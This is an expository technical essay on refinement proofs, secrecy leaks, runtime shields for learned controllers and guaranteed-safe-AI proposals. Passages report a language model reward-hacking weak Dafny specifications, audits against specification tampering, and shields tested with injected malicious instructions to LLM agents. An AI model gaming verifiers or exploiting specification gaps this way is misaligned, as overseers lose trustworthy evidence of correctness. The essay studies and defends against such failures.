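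For the vehicle, let the reference speed at a distance of d metres be √(10d) − 0.5 m/s, for d from 10 to 40. A network that stays within 0.5 m/s of this reference obeys the stopping rule. The reference changes by at most 0.5 m/s per metre. If the network does too, and its error on the examples is at most 0.1 m/s, it is guaranteed to stay within 0.5 m/s of the reference when every distance lies within 0.4 metres of an example, which 38 examples can ensure. A system with four state variables and 38 values for each would need about two million examples. Alsmeier and colleagues do rely on large training sets, and their simulated test case, a chemical reactor, has four state variables.

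The proof has conditions that are hard to check. A planner's choice can jump when a different limit becomes binding, so the nearest example must also lie in the same smooth region as the current state. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that dense examples alone do not ensure this, and that engineers have to tune the spacing by judgement. Their suggested methods for finding L₁ include comparing nearby states, which can miss the steepest place, and the guarantee then depends on an estimate. Earlier work instead tested the network on random samples, which gives a statistical guarantee.

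A verifier can directly measure the error of a small network. *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes a network with three hidden layers of eight nodes each and 177 parameters. The researchers verified that its action always stays within the allowed range and never differs from the planner's by more than 0.000905. They also proved that the system settles into a region around its target where the planner's estimate of the remaining cost is at most 0.63, though it may not settle at the target itself. In 60 simulated runs of 120 steps, the system stayed within the proved limits.

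The figure of 0.63 is about 770,000 times the square of the deviation, so a tiny error in the action can leave a fairly weak guarantee for the whole system. However, halving the error reduces the limit to a quarter of its value.

### Can a concession permit anything?

The main objection to retrenchment, which Banach and colleagues admit, is that developers can make the concession as weak as they like. If W is "false" or C is "true", the obligation holds for every component, including a speed controller that always picks 50 m/s. Banach and colleagues also define a default retrenchment, whose concession describes whatever the component does when it departs from the specification. It can relate more or less any two systems. Approximate refinement has the same weakness, since a tolerance of 50 m/s would accept every controller in these examples.

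They reply that the concession is part of the written definition, so anyone can see how far the component may depart from its specification. They compare retrenchment to ordinary language, which is useful even though people can talk nonsense in it. Once a concession is fixed, the obligation can also rule out faulty programs. Suppose a programmer adds 1 m/s to the speed by mistake. If the reading is 40 metres but only 38 are free, the controller picks 21 m/s, needs 44.1 metres to stop and overruns by 6.1. This exceeds the 2-metre concession, so the program fails the obligation.

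The reply is convincing if the team writes the concession before it sees the new component, because the obligation can then serve as an acceptance rule. If the team derives the concession from the component afterwards, the proof is bound to succeed, and the only safeguard left is a person who reads the concession and objects, since no calculation can show that a 2-metre overrun is too much. For this reason, Banach and colleagues insist that users and suppliers review each concession together.

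A long series of retrenchments makes such a review harder. With two in a row, a concession may apply in the first, the second or both, which gives three ways to depart from the original specification. With ten, there are 1,023 ways, unless the developers can rule some out. As with ordinary refinements, a team can avoid this by proving each version against the original specification, with one concession that stays the same.

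Developers can also replace a broad concession with several narrow ones. In *Structuring Retrenchments in B by Decomposition*, Poppleton and Banach prove results for splitting a coarse retrenchment into parts. Splitting can separate the cases where the component refines its specification from those where it does so approximately or not at all. For example, if the distance sensor is accurate to 0.2 metres at readings below 5 metres, a separate clause for short range can reduce the permitted overrun there from 2 metres to 0.2, which could let the vehicle park close to a wall.

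## What can a valid refinement proof miss?

A component can meet its specification exactly, with a correct proof, and still do something that the specification's authors would never have accepted. The best-known example concerns secrets. Let v be a variable that anybody can see and h a secret bit. The program

v := 0 ⊓ v := 1

sets v to either value and leaves h alone. The program v := h refines it, because it also ends with v equal to 0 or 1 and h unchanged. But anybody who reads v afterwards knows the secret. This is the refinement paradox. According to *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011), Jacob showed in the 1980s that a correct implementation can lose the secrecy of its specification.

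Suppose a delivery van has 40 metres of clear road ahead, and its specification lets the controller pick 18 or 19 m/s. Both speeds obey the stopping rule. Let h be 1 if the van carries cash and 0 otherwise. A controller that picks 18 + h m/s refines the specification, and every safety proof still holds, but a thief who measures the van's speed can tell whether it carries cash.

### Single runs and sets of runs

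*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) explains the paradox by treating a system as the set of its possible runs. Many requirements apply to each run separately, such as "the vehicle can stop in time" or "the program never writes to the network after reading a file". If every run meets such a requirement, the remaining runs still meet it after some are removed. Refinement preserves these requirements because it settles open choices, which removes runs.

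Secrecy depends on which runs exist side by side.

| Secret h | Final v | v := 0 ⊓ v := 1 | v := h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | possible | possible |
| 0 | 1 | possible | impossible |
| 1 | 0 | possible | impossible |
| 1 | 1 | possible | possible |

Both runs of v := h are also runs of the first program, so neither is wrong in itself. But in the first program, an observer who sees v = 1 cannot tell whether h is 0 or 1, because there is a run for each value. The refinement removes the run where h is 0.

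Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on the whole set of runs a hyperproperty. A limit on average response time is another example. If a system's runs take 0.4, 0.6 and 1.4 seconds, the average is 0.8 seconds, which meets a limit of 1 second. A refinement may keep only the slowest run, which raises the average to 1.4 seconds and breaks the limit.

Refinement preserves a hyperproperty in general only if every subset of an acceptable set of runs is also acceptable. Some definitions of secrecy, such as observational determinism, meet this condition. Observational determinism requires any two runs that look the same to an outsider at the start to continue looking the same, and removing runs cannot create a pair that breaks this rule. Generalised noninterference does not meet the condition, because it requires that for any two runs there be a third with the secret inputs of one and the public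 events of the other, and a refinement can remove that third run.

Observational determinism is also easier to check. A developer can put two copies of the program side by side, give them the same public inputs and different secrets, and prove by ordinary methods that their public results agree. The controller 18 + h fails because one copy gives 18 and the other 19. However, the specification can no longer leave open anything that outsiders can see, so it cannot allow the van a free choice between two speeds.

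Replacing the open choice with a fair coin also blocks the leak. After the coin, v differs from h with probability ½, whatever h is, but after v := h the probability is 0, so v := h does not refine the coin. *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL* (2012) states secrecy as a guessing game of this kind, which refinement preserves. It also notes that the original program never guaranteed v ≠ h from any starting state, because the open choice could always set v to h. On this reading, the specification was insecure from the start. But the coin removes the developer's freedom to choose, too.

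### Adding the observer's ignorance to the state

In *The Shadow Knows*, Morgan (2006) looked for a rule that keeps open choices and forbids only the refinements that reveal something. The paper adds a variable H, the "shadow" of h, which holds the set of values that h might still have, as far as an observer who knows the program text can tell. Suppose h may be 0, 1, 2 or 3. After v := h mod 2, which makes public whether h is odd, H is {0, 2} or {1, 3}. After v := h, H contains only the true value of h.

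The new definition of refinement also compares the shadows. Every outcome of the new program must match an outcome of the old one with the same v and h, and the new shadow must contain everything in the old one, so the observer may know less than before but not more. If the observer knows nothing about the bit h, v := 0 ⊓ v := 1 leaves H = {0, 1}, while v := h leaves H with a single value. The paradoxical step from the first to the second is therefore no longer a refinement.

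The same result follows from weakest preconditions. Write P(h = 1) for "as far as the observer knows, h may be 1". Then

wp.(v := 0 ⊓ v := 1).P(h = 1) = P(h = 1)

wp.(v := h).P(h = 1) = (h = 1)

The first program preserves the observer's doubt. The second leaves "h may be 1" true only if h really is 1.

Refinements that involve only visible variables stay valid, so developers need not search the whole program for secrets before each step. This convenience forces a strong assumption about the observer. One might expect that v := h ; v := 0 is safe, because it wipes v at the end. But suppose the next statement, v :∈ T, sets v to any value of its type. Wiping v just before that has no lasting effect, and "any value" includes the one v already has, so

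v := h ; v := 0 ; v :∈ T = v := h ; v :∈ T ⊑ v := h

Every step uses only rules for visible variables, but the leak returns. In a longer version of the paper, also called *The Shadow Knows* (2007), Morgan concludes that the theory must assume an observer who remembers earlier values of v and sees which branch the program takes. For such an observer, h := 0 ⊓ h := 1 reveals h, while a single step that picks h from {0, 1} does not.

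Morgan's test case is a puzzle about three cryptographers at dinner. Somebody has paid the bill, and they want to know whether it was one of them, without learning which one. Each pair flips a coin that the third cannot see. Each cryptographer then announces whether the two coins they can see differ, but reverses the answer if they paid. The number of "differ" answers is odd exactly when one of the three paid. Morgan derived this protocol from a one-line specification using steps that preserve ignorance.

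A small change to the protocol shows what the shadow rule excludes. Suppose the coins count as 0 and 1, and each cryptographer announces one coin minus the other, plus 1 if they paid. The coins still cancel in the total, so the final answer is right and ordinary refinement accepts the protocol. But a cryptographer can announce 2 only if they paid, so the shadow rule rejects it.

The specification itself reveals whether one of the three paid, so Morgan proves only that the protocol reveals no more than the specification does.

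### How likely a correct guess is

A shadow lists the values that remain possible but not how likely they are. *Compositional closure for Bayes Risk in probabilistic noninterference* (McIver, Meinicke and Morgan, 2010) uses probabilities instead. In its example, Box 0 holds two black balls, Box 1 one of each colour and Box 2 two white balls. The program secretly picks a box at random, draws a ball, shows it and puts it back. Before the draw, an observer guesses the box correctly with probability 1/3. The draw doubles this to 2/3, because a white ball comes from Box 2 with probability 2/3 and a black one comes from Box 0 with the same probability. The shadow would record only that a white ball rules out Box 0.

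McIver and colleagues show that a new program can pass the test of not raising the thief's chance of guessing the load above the old program's, yet raise it when both are used inside a larger program. For example, suppose the van has one of four equally likely loads, numbered 0 to 3. One program reveals whether the number is odd, and another reveals whether it is at least 2. Either program raises the thief's chance from ¼ to ½. If a later part of the system also reveals whether the number is odd, the thief learns nothing new after the first program but knows the load exactly after the second.

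Their refinement order therefore requires that the chance not rise in any surrounding program, and they give a direct definition so that developers need not check every one. The order also protects three other measures of secrecy, including Shannon entropy. Their model has no demonic choice, however, so it cannot yet describe a specification that leaves choices open. *Hidden-Markov Program Algebra with iteration* (2011) extends this kind of refinement to programs that may run forever. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) notes that methods for sequential programs ignore intermediate steps, through which a concurrent program can leak secrets.

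### Time, side effects and other omissions

Secrecy is one of many things that a specification may leave out. Jaeger and Hardin (2009), in *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, imagine a malicious developer who has to deliver a machine-checked proof and wants to hide a trap behind it. Their examples use B, a development method based on refinement:

- An airlock must never have both doors open. The developer's program for opening one door also opens the other, waits, and locks it again before the operation ends. The proof goes through because the rule applies only between operations.
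- A program for reading files has the precondition that the file exists. If somebody asks for a missing file, the developer's version creates a hidden one that contains confidential data.
- A program must return a list of accounts in a fixed order. The developer's version first waits 10 or 20 units of time, depending on whether the administrator's password comes before a chosen guess. Repeated guesses then reveal the password.

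The speed controller has the same problem with time. Suppose the vehicle is moving at 10 m/s when the controller reads a free distance of 40 metres. Three seconds later, it sets the speed to 20 m/s. The stored distance is still 40, so the stopping rule holds, but only 10 metres of road are left.

Developers can repair many of these omissions by extending the specification. If t is a clock, the condition t ≤ t₀ + 0.05 gives the controller a twentieth of a second to finish, and ordinary refinement preserves the limit. A specification can limit energy use in the same way. For the missing file, Jaeger and Hardin recommend turning the precondition into a test inside the program, so that the program does nothing if the file does not exist. The airlock's specification needs a rule that also covers the states within an operation.

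A refinement proof can protect only what the model contains. Morgan's list of changeable variables prevents a program from altering the stored distance, but not from overheating the brakes if no variable records their temperature. Refinement can also add variables, which need their own checks. *Refinement-based Specification and Security Analysis of Separation Kernels* (2017), which concerns small operating systems that keep programs apart, proves that a refinement preserves security if the developers check the conditions for the new variables.

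### When an optimiser makes the open choices

Jaeger and Hardin needed a malicious developer because most programmers settle an open choice harmlessly. Somebody who has to pick 18 or 19 m/s will probably just type 18. An optimiser takes whichever option scores higher. Suppose engineers train the van's controller to save energy and to deliver on time, with a larger bonus for delivering cash on time. It may well learn to drive at 19 m/s with cash on board and at 18 m/s otherwise. This is the controller 18 + h, which leaks whether the van is carrying cash, although nobody intended it to.

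The optimiser can choose any behaviour the specification permits. The stated guarantees hold whichever it chooses, but where the specification leaves a choice open, engineers should expect the behaviour that scores highest, which may be one no programmer would have considered.

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to write Dafny programs. A program earned a reward of 1 if Dafny verified it against the given specification, and 0.1 if it only compiled. Programs that changed the specification or switched off the verifier earned nothing. On 265 problems kept out of training, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

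Tan then read the model's programs for five problems. For a task called Cowbell Packing, the specification required only that the result not be negative, and the model returned 0. For a task about farm area, the specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the model called it. Because Tan examined so few problems, the thesis does not show how much of the gain came from such shortcuts.

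The proofs in both cases were valid. In the cowbell task, the proof ruled out negative results and would have ruled out a crash, but it could not rule out returning 0, because that refines the specification. Only a postcondition that defined the right answer would have ruled it out. The farm program is correct as software, and its only fault is that writing it taught the model nothing about solving the problem.

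Tan next had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, rate a wider pool of 2,334 tasks and kept 1,149 with more faithful, less revealing and harder specifications. Training on these, with up to four attempts per task, raised the share of verified programs from 9.7% to 31.1%. The lower figure does not measure the earlier cheating, because the tasks were also harder.

An optimiser may also change the specification itself. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) guards against this with an audit that overrides the verifier. The audit extracts the specification from each submitted program and requires it to match the original exactly. It also checks for statements that make the verifier assume what it should prove. A verified program with an altered specification scores below a partial proof of the original. With this reward, the models verified 93.5%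 of unseen tasks on one benchmark, up from 66.1%. The audit would still accept the cowbell program, because its specification is unchanged.

The same difficulty arises in mathematics, where a checked statement may not be the intended one. In January 2026 the AI system Aristotle produced a proof for problem 728 on a list of questions posed by Paul Erdős. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the wording on the problem's website was vague, and that the first proof settled one reading, though it was unclear whether Erdős had meant that one. A second formal proof followed two days later, and the problem now counts as solved. The proof assistant could confirm that each proof was valid, but it could not determine which reading was correct.

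Optimisers can also help find such gaps before they matter. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of unsolved problems stated in Lean that AI systems periodically try to solve. When a system solves one, people check whether the formal statement was faulty and, if so, revise it. Engineers could similarly test the van's specification by training a controller against it and studying the controller's behaviour. However, they would find only the gaps that the training objective rewards the controller for exploiting. For example, a controller trained only for speed might never reveal the cargo, so the engineers would not learn that the specification allows it to.

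## Can a learned component be left free inside proved limits?

Training a controller against its specification finds some of the gaps in the specification, but a learned controller may also violate it. Engineers can prevent this by placing a small proved program, called a filter or shield, between the controller and the vehicle. When the controller proposes an action, the filter passes it on only if that action lies in the safety envelope, the set of actions that engineers have proved acceptable in the current state. Otherwise, the filter substitutes a fallback that they have also proved acceptable.

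### One proof for every controller

Let the learned controller C write its proposed speed into a variable u, and let the envelope be the stopping rule for every distance:

Env = v : [d ≥ 0, 0 ≤ v ∧ v² ≤ 10d]

Filter = if 0 ≤ u ∧ u² ≤ 10d then v := u else v := 0

For every controller C that finishes and changes only u,

Env ⊑ C ; Filter

The proof replaces C with u : [true, true], which may set u to any value at all. Whatever that value is, the filter satisfies Env. If the test succeeds, u obeys the stopping rule, and if it fails, the vehicle gets a speed of 0, which obeys the rule at any distance. Every C that finishes and changes only u refines u : [true, true], so by monotonicity the result holds for C too. (No other program reads u, so Env can ignore it.)

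The proof does not depend on C's weights, so engineers can retrain C every night without redoing the proof. A learned index gets the same benefit from the exact search around its model. The guarantee also covers a half-trained controller that proposes speeds at random. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) says that every policy under a shield is safe, both during and after learning. According to the survey *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022), formal methods usually treat the AI system as a black box that might act as an adversary, which is the same assumption that demonic choice expresses.

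Meeting the two conditions on C takes some engineering. A network may take too long to answer, so the filter needs a timer and must use the fallback if no proposal arrives in time. C also must not be able to overwrite d or the filter, so it usually has to run separately from them.

The theorem covers only what Env requires. A controller that always proposes 50 m/s meets those requirements, because the filter keeps the vehicle at a standstill on any ordinary stretch of road. Engineers still need a test score to find out whether a retrained controller drives well. The filter does not protect secrets either, since a van can still reveal its load by choosing between two acceptable speeds.

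### There must always be a next action

The fallback v := 0 is unrealistic because a moving vehicle cannot stop at once. Suppose the controller decides once a second, and the vehicle is moving at 10 m/s with a stationary obstacle 40 metres ahead. The stopping rule allows 20 m/s. But after one second at that speed, the vehicle has only 20 metres left and needs 40 to stop. No action is then acceptable, so a specification for the next second would be a miracle.

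The chosen speed must therefore leave room for one second of travel and then for braking:

v + v²/10 ≤ d

At 40 metres, this lowers the limit from 20 to about 15.6 m/s. The vehicle would need 50.4 metres to stop from 18 m/s, so if the learned controller proposes that speed, the filter cuts it to about 15.6 m/s.

With v₀ for the current speed, the whole filter has two cases:

- If v₀ + v₀²/10 > d, brake fully for the next second.
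- Otherwise, move to the proposed speed, or to the highest v that satisfies the rule if the proposal is higher.

The invariant is that the vehicle can stop in time, v² ≤ 10d, at every decision. In the first case, the vehicle brakes for one second, covering v₀ − 2.5 metres and slowing by 5 m/s. Its braking distance falls from v₀²/10 to (v₀ − 5)²/10, which is also a reduction of v₀ − 2.5 metres, so the margin stays the same. (If v₀ is below 5 m/s, the vehicle stops within the second.) In the second case, the vehicle travels at most v metres in the second, where v is the highest speed allowed, and the rule leaves a further v²/10 metres for braking. The invariant holds at the next decision in both cases, so braking is always available as the next action.

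Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023), in *CESAR*, give the general form of this rule for a train that must stop before a given point. If the train can accelerate at A, brake at B and may wait up to T seconds between decisions, it may accelerate only if the distance left is more than

vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B

With A = 0, T = 1 and B = 5, this is the vehicle's rule. Each action has its own condition, so at 10 m/s a vehicle needs 20 metres to hold its speed for a second but 25.4 metres to accelerate at 2 m/s².

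Their tool finds such conditions automatically. The engineer describes the physics, the possible actions and the safety requirement, and leaves the conditions blank. The tool treats the problem as a game, computes the states from which a perfect controller could stay safe for ever, and allows an action if one step of it is sure to end in such a state. For the train, braking is always the safest action, so the tool only has to analyse a single long braking. Where a controller must switch between actions to stay safe, the tool considers a limited number of switches, so it may miss some safe states. Kabra and colleagues also require a proof that at least one action is acceptable in every state the envelope covers.

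Two envelopes that each pass this check can fail it when combined, so engineers have to check the combined envelope. For example, if a rule for fast roads required at least 17 m/s, no speed would satisfy both that rule and the 15.6 m/s limit.

### Different ways to build the filter

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) divides a filter into a monitor that checks the proposed action, a fallback policy, and a scheme for intervening. Designs differ in where these parts come from and in how abruptly the filter takes over.

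The Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers trust. A switch gives control to the simple one when the system gets close to states from which it could no longer recover. A 1998 conference paper, cited in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), presented Simplex as a way to upgrade control systems safely while they run. Simplex was thus meant to make changes in behaviour acceptable, although the new controller was ordinary software rather than a learned component.

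Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, applied the idea to programs that learn from rewards. They write the safety requirement in temporal logic, which can express rules such as "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". Before training starts, a computer combines the requirement with a coarse model of the surroundings and solves the resulting game to produce a shield. The model can omit anything irrelevant to safety, but it must cover everything the real surroundings could do that affects safety. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions or corrects its unsafe choices, and it forbids only actions that could lead to a violation. In their example, the shield has to slow a car heading for a cliff long before it reaches the edge.

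Control barrier functions suit systems that move continuously. Such a function gives every state a number that is zero or more in the safe region, and the filter chooses actions that keep it from falling below zero. The usual filter solves a small optimisation problem at each moment to find the safe action closest to the proposal. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoid the optimisation. Their filter repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre from the current state and records the smallest safety margin h along the way. It then mixes the proposed command with the backup command, giving the backup a weight of

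λ = e^(−β·h)

where β sets how sharply the filter reacts, and λ is 1 if h is zero or less. For the vehicle, the backup manoeuvre is full braking and the margin is d − v²/10. Let β be 0.5 per metre, and suppose the learned controller asks for an acceleration of 1 m/s². With a margin of 20 metres, the backup has almost no weight and the vehicle gets what the controller asked for. With 4 metres, the backup's weight is 0.135 and the acceleration falls to 0.19 m/s². At zero, the vehicle brakes fully. Unlike the simple filter, this one slightly changes commands that were already acceptable, but the vehicle never feels a sudden switch.

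Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, derive two monitors from a computer-checked proof about a controller that leaves choices open, such as accelerating or coasting. The controller monitor checks whether the proof allows a proposed action. The model monitor checks whether the vehicle's last movement matched the equations used in the proof. As long as both conditions hold, the safety proof carries over to any learning algorithm. They point out that Simplex transfers only an existing controller, not the proof about it. When the model monitor detects a mismatch, the learner may take any action and tries to return to states that the model describes correctly, but the proof does not guarantee safety during that time.

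### Learning with and without a shield

Penalties for accidents were also a poor substitute for a shield in recent experiments. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested an agent that gained 1 point for reaching a goal and lost 1 for slipping into lava. One version of the shield blocked actions whose risk exceeded 1%, and another used a limit of 0.1%. With either version, the agent earned high rewards early and made few mistakes, averaged over 5 runs. Without a shield, it also reached a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. In a second task, the shielded agent learned to avoid an adversary reliably, but the unshielded agent never did.

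These shields require the probability of each outcome. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested shields that learn the probabilities during training, in 21 configurations with 100 runs each. In most environments they allowed about as many violations as a shield given the true probabilities. Unshielded agents were generally less safe even with a strong penalty, because frequent rewards outweighed the occasional accident. Reward dropped when the shield was first updated, after 1,000 episodes, and recovered as the agent adapted.

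But the learned probabilities may be wrong. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared shields that allow for this uncertainty with shields that treat the estimates as exact. Treating the estimates as exact often gave strong rewards, but it provided no guarantee, and the agent sometimes behaved unsafely.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proves a guarantee for a shield that improves as it learns. In one example, it is not known exactly how strongly a train accelerates or brakes for a given command. The shield starts with cautious limits on these unknown numbers and tightens them as measurements come in. Each tightening uses up part of a fixed allowance ε for error, and the train is safe for ever with probability at least 1 − ε. The learner may decide which measurements to combine, but only before seeing their values,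 because otherwise it could pick those that happened to overstate how well the brakes work.

In the four case studies, shielded agents never crashed. Unshielded agents reached unsafe states during training, and in all but one environment they still did so after training. Switching off the learning of limits made the final policy worse in every case. All these results come from simulations, where the researchers could ensure that the model matched the environment.

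### Filters for language-model agents

Software agents built on language models act by calling tools, for example to send a message or place an order, and a filter, or shield, can check each call. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) tested a shield on a model that planned deliveries in a simulation. The shield refused an average of 2.4 calls in runs where the researchers injected malicious instructions and 4.6 in harmless runs, so it interfered more with runs that would never have broken a rule. The sample was small and the model's behaviour varied from run to run.

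The researchers therefore ran a larger test with a simple planner that ignored the rules, so that the shield was the only difference between runs. The shield refused at least one call in 308 runs. In 80.5% of these, the planner found a permitted way to deliver, typically after two extra tool calls. In the other 60, it gave up because no permitted destination was within reach. The overall delivery rate fell by 15 percentage points. The shield could always refuse a call, so the envelope was never empty, but it did not always contain a way to finish the job.

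An agent may have a duty to report something before it stops, so doing nothing is not always acceptable. *MENTOR* (2026) compares agent shields partly by whether they track such duties and prevent the agent from ending its task while one is unmet. It also compares them by whether a fixed program or another language model decides if an action complies. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) makes this second comparison too. GuardAgent, one of the systems it covers, uses another model as the judge, while the paper's own system, FORGE, always gives the same verdict for the same history.

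The refinement argument applies only if the filter's test implies the envelope specification. Engineers can prove this for a rule such as "never send a customer's address to an outside server". If a language model makes the decision instead, they can only measure how often it is right, so the guarantee has the same limits as any other test score. An attacker who can influence what the model reads may also be able to change its decision.

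### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Fighter aircraft provide the longest practical experience with this pattern, although there the filter overrides a human pilot rather than a learned component. Undamaged aircraft that fly into the ground account for 26% of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. Pilots can lose consciousness in a tight turn or lose track of which way is up. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the predicted flight path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft level at the last moment, pulls up at 5 g and returns control to the pilot.

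Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes how the automatic ground-collision system Auto GCAS rescued a student who had fainted in a turn of more than 8 g and was less than four seconds from the ground. Its designers gave it three priorities in a fixed order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. In testing, it made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since late 2014. A company executive still gave these figures, as a minimum, in December 2026, when Israel chose the system for its F-16s (NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), in Russian). The Air Force had expected it to save 10 lives over the F-16's remaining service. This is strong evidence that a last-moment override can work for years in aircraft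 whose pilots dislike interference, but it comes from tests and use, which do not prove that the override will work for every possible pilot.

A version for light aircraft interfered far more. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) simulated more than 60,000 situations, and the system prevented a collision in 98.5% of them. They then replayed 8,241 recorded flight segments of Cessna 172s, about 3,400 hours in all, and found that the system would have taken over at least once in 34% of them, mostly during practice landings. Military aircraft may fly low anywhere, but light aircraft mostly do so near runways, where being close to the ground is normal. Switching the system off inside rectangles around runways reduced the share of affected segments in one month from 60% to 34%, and most of the remaining activations occurred just outside the rectangles.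 The recordings contained only about one position per second, so the researchers had to estimate details such as bank angle.

Singletary and colleagues tested their blended filter on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in September 2024. Over five flights, a pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, and the filter passed all 14 test points. In one test, it kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly through both limits. The g-force briefly exceeded its 4 g limit by a fraction of a g. In their mathematical model, limiting the command was enough to limit the g-force, but the real aircraft responded with a delay and overshot slightly. The proof was correct, but it relied on a model that did not exactly match the aircraft.

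### What caution costs

Engineers account for such differences by assuming the worst case, which shrinks the envelope. The table shows the highest speed the vehicle's filter would allow with 40 metres of measured free distance.

| Time between decisions | Braking assumed | Allowance for sensor error | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 m/s² | none | 20.0 m/s |
| 0.1 s | 5 m/s² | none | 19.5 m/s |
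| 1 s | 5 m/s² | none | 15.6 m/s |
| 1 s | 5 m/s² | 2 m | 15.1 m/s |
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | none | 14.3 m/s |
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 2 m | 13.9 m/s |

Deciding ten times a second recovers most of the loss. Learning about the brakes also helps. If measurements show that they always deliver at least 4.8 m/s², a shield like that of Feng and colleagues could raise the speed limit from 14.3 to 15.4 m/s. Both improvements change the filter, not the learned controller, so each needs its own proof. Improving the controller alone cannot raise the speed above what the envelope allows.

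If engineers reward the controller for speed inside a tight envelope, it will probably learn to drive at the limit whenever it can, or to propose 50 m/s and let the filter reduce it. The vehicle then spends much of its time in states where the filter's margin is zero and any error in the model matters.

### When the filter is wrong about the state

The filter uses the measured distance, so a reading that is 2 metres too long can still make the vehicle overrun by 2 metres. The proof remains valid, but it only covers the vehicle's position according to the reading. One of the activations that Hook and colleagues examined was a false alarm caused by wrong elevation data.

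A model monitor catches some of these errors. At 15 m/s, a reading of 40 metres should be followed a second later by one of 25, so a reading of 33 would reveal an error. But a sensor that always reads 2 metres too long shows 42 and then 27, which differ by the expected 15, so the monitor detects nothing. Fulton and Platzer assume that the learner observes the whole state directly. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that their method works on a symbolic state, meaning quantities such as position and speed, and not on camera images.

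The theorem holds for every controller, but it does not cover a learned model that estimates the distance from images. If nothing limits that model's errors, it could report 40 metres when the car is just in front of a wall, and the filter would accept 15.6 m/s. Engineers can therefore retrain the controller without new evidence, but each time they retrain the distance model they need a new limit on its errors. They can avoid this by giving the filter its distance from a separate sensor, such as a radar, whose errors they have measured and which does not change when the distance model does.

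## What do proposals for guaranteed safe AI take from refinement?

The proof for the filtered vehicle relies on assumptions about the road, for example that the obstacle ahead does not move. Some AI safety researchers want developers of powerful AI systems to write down all such assumptions and prove that the system is safe if they hold. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named this family of proposals. The test it proposes is close to refinement, but it is about what happens in the world rather than a program's variables.

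### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues build a guarantee from these parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. It should cover every effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, err on the side of caution.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. It should express the risks that a society is willing to run, ideally after public deliberation.
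- The verifier produces evidence, open to audit, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

A specification can restrict outputs without a world model, as in "the speed never exceeds 20 m/s", but it needs one to restrict outcomes, as in "the vehicle hits nobody". The evidence may be a proof, an upper limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate that approaches the true value as computing time grows.

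They argue that testing alone cannot provide this because testers can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

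They grade each part by how much safety it would give if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges | Ad-hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, checked against models that people made | Plain language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
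| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Proved to be a sound abstraction of physical laws | Logic, with neural networks recognising some human concepts | Automated search for failures from outside |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers every possible world | Written by AI in parts that people audit | Automated search that also looks inside the system |
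| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Search that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want | Search as at level 6, combined with looking inside |
| 8 | | | Search with a known limit on what it has not yet covered |
| 9 | | | Proved limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The stopping rule is a level 3 specification, and the proofs about it are at level 9 or 10.

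### The parts as a refinement

Suppose a pedestrian is 40 metres ahead of the vehicle and may walk towards it at up to 2 m/s. The controller C picks a speed v, the vehicle keeps that speed for one second, and then it brakes at 5 m/s². It covers v + v²/10 metres and stops after 1 + v/5 seconds. If u is the pedestrian's speed, the world model is

World = u :∈ [0, 2] ; gap := d − (v + v²/10) − u·(1 + v/5)

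where u :∈ [0, 2] sets u to any value from 0 to 2, and gap is the distance left when the vehicle stops. The specification requires this gap not to be negative. The verifier has to prove

v, u, gap : [d = 40, gap ≥ 0] ⊑ C ; World

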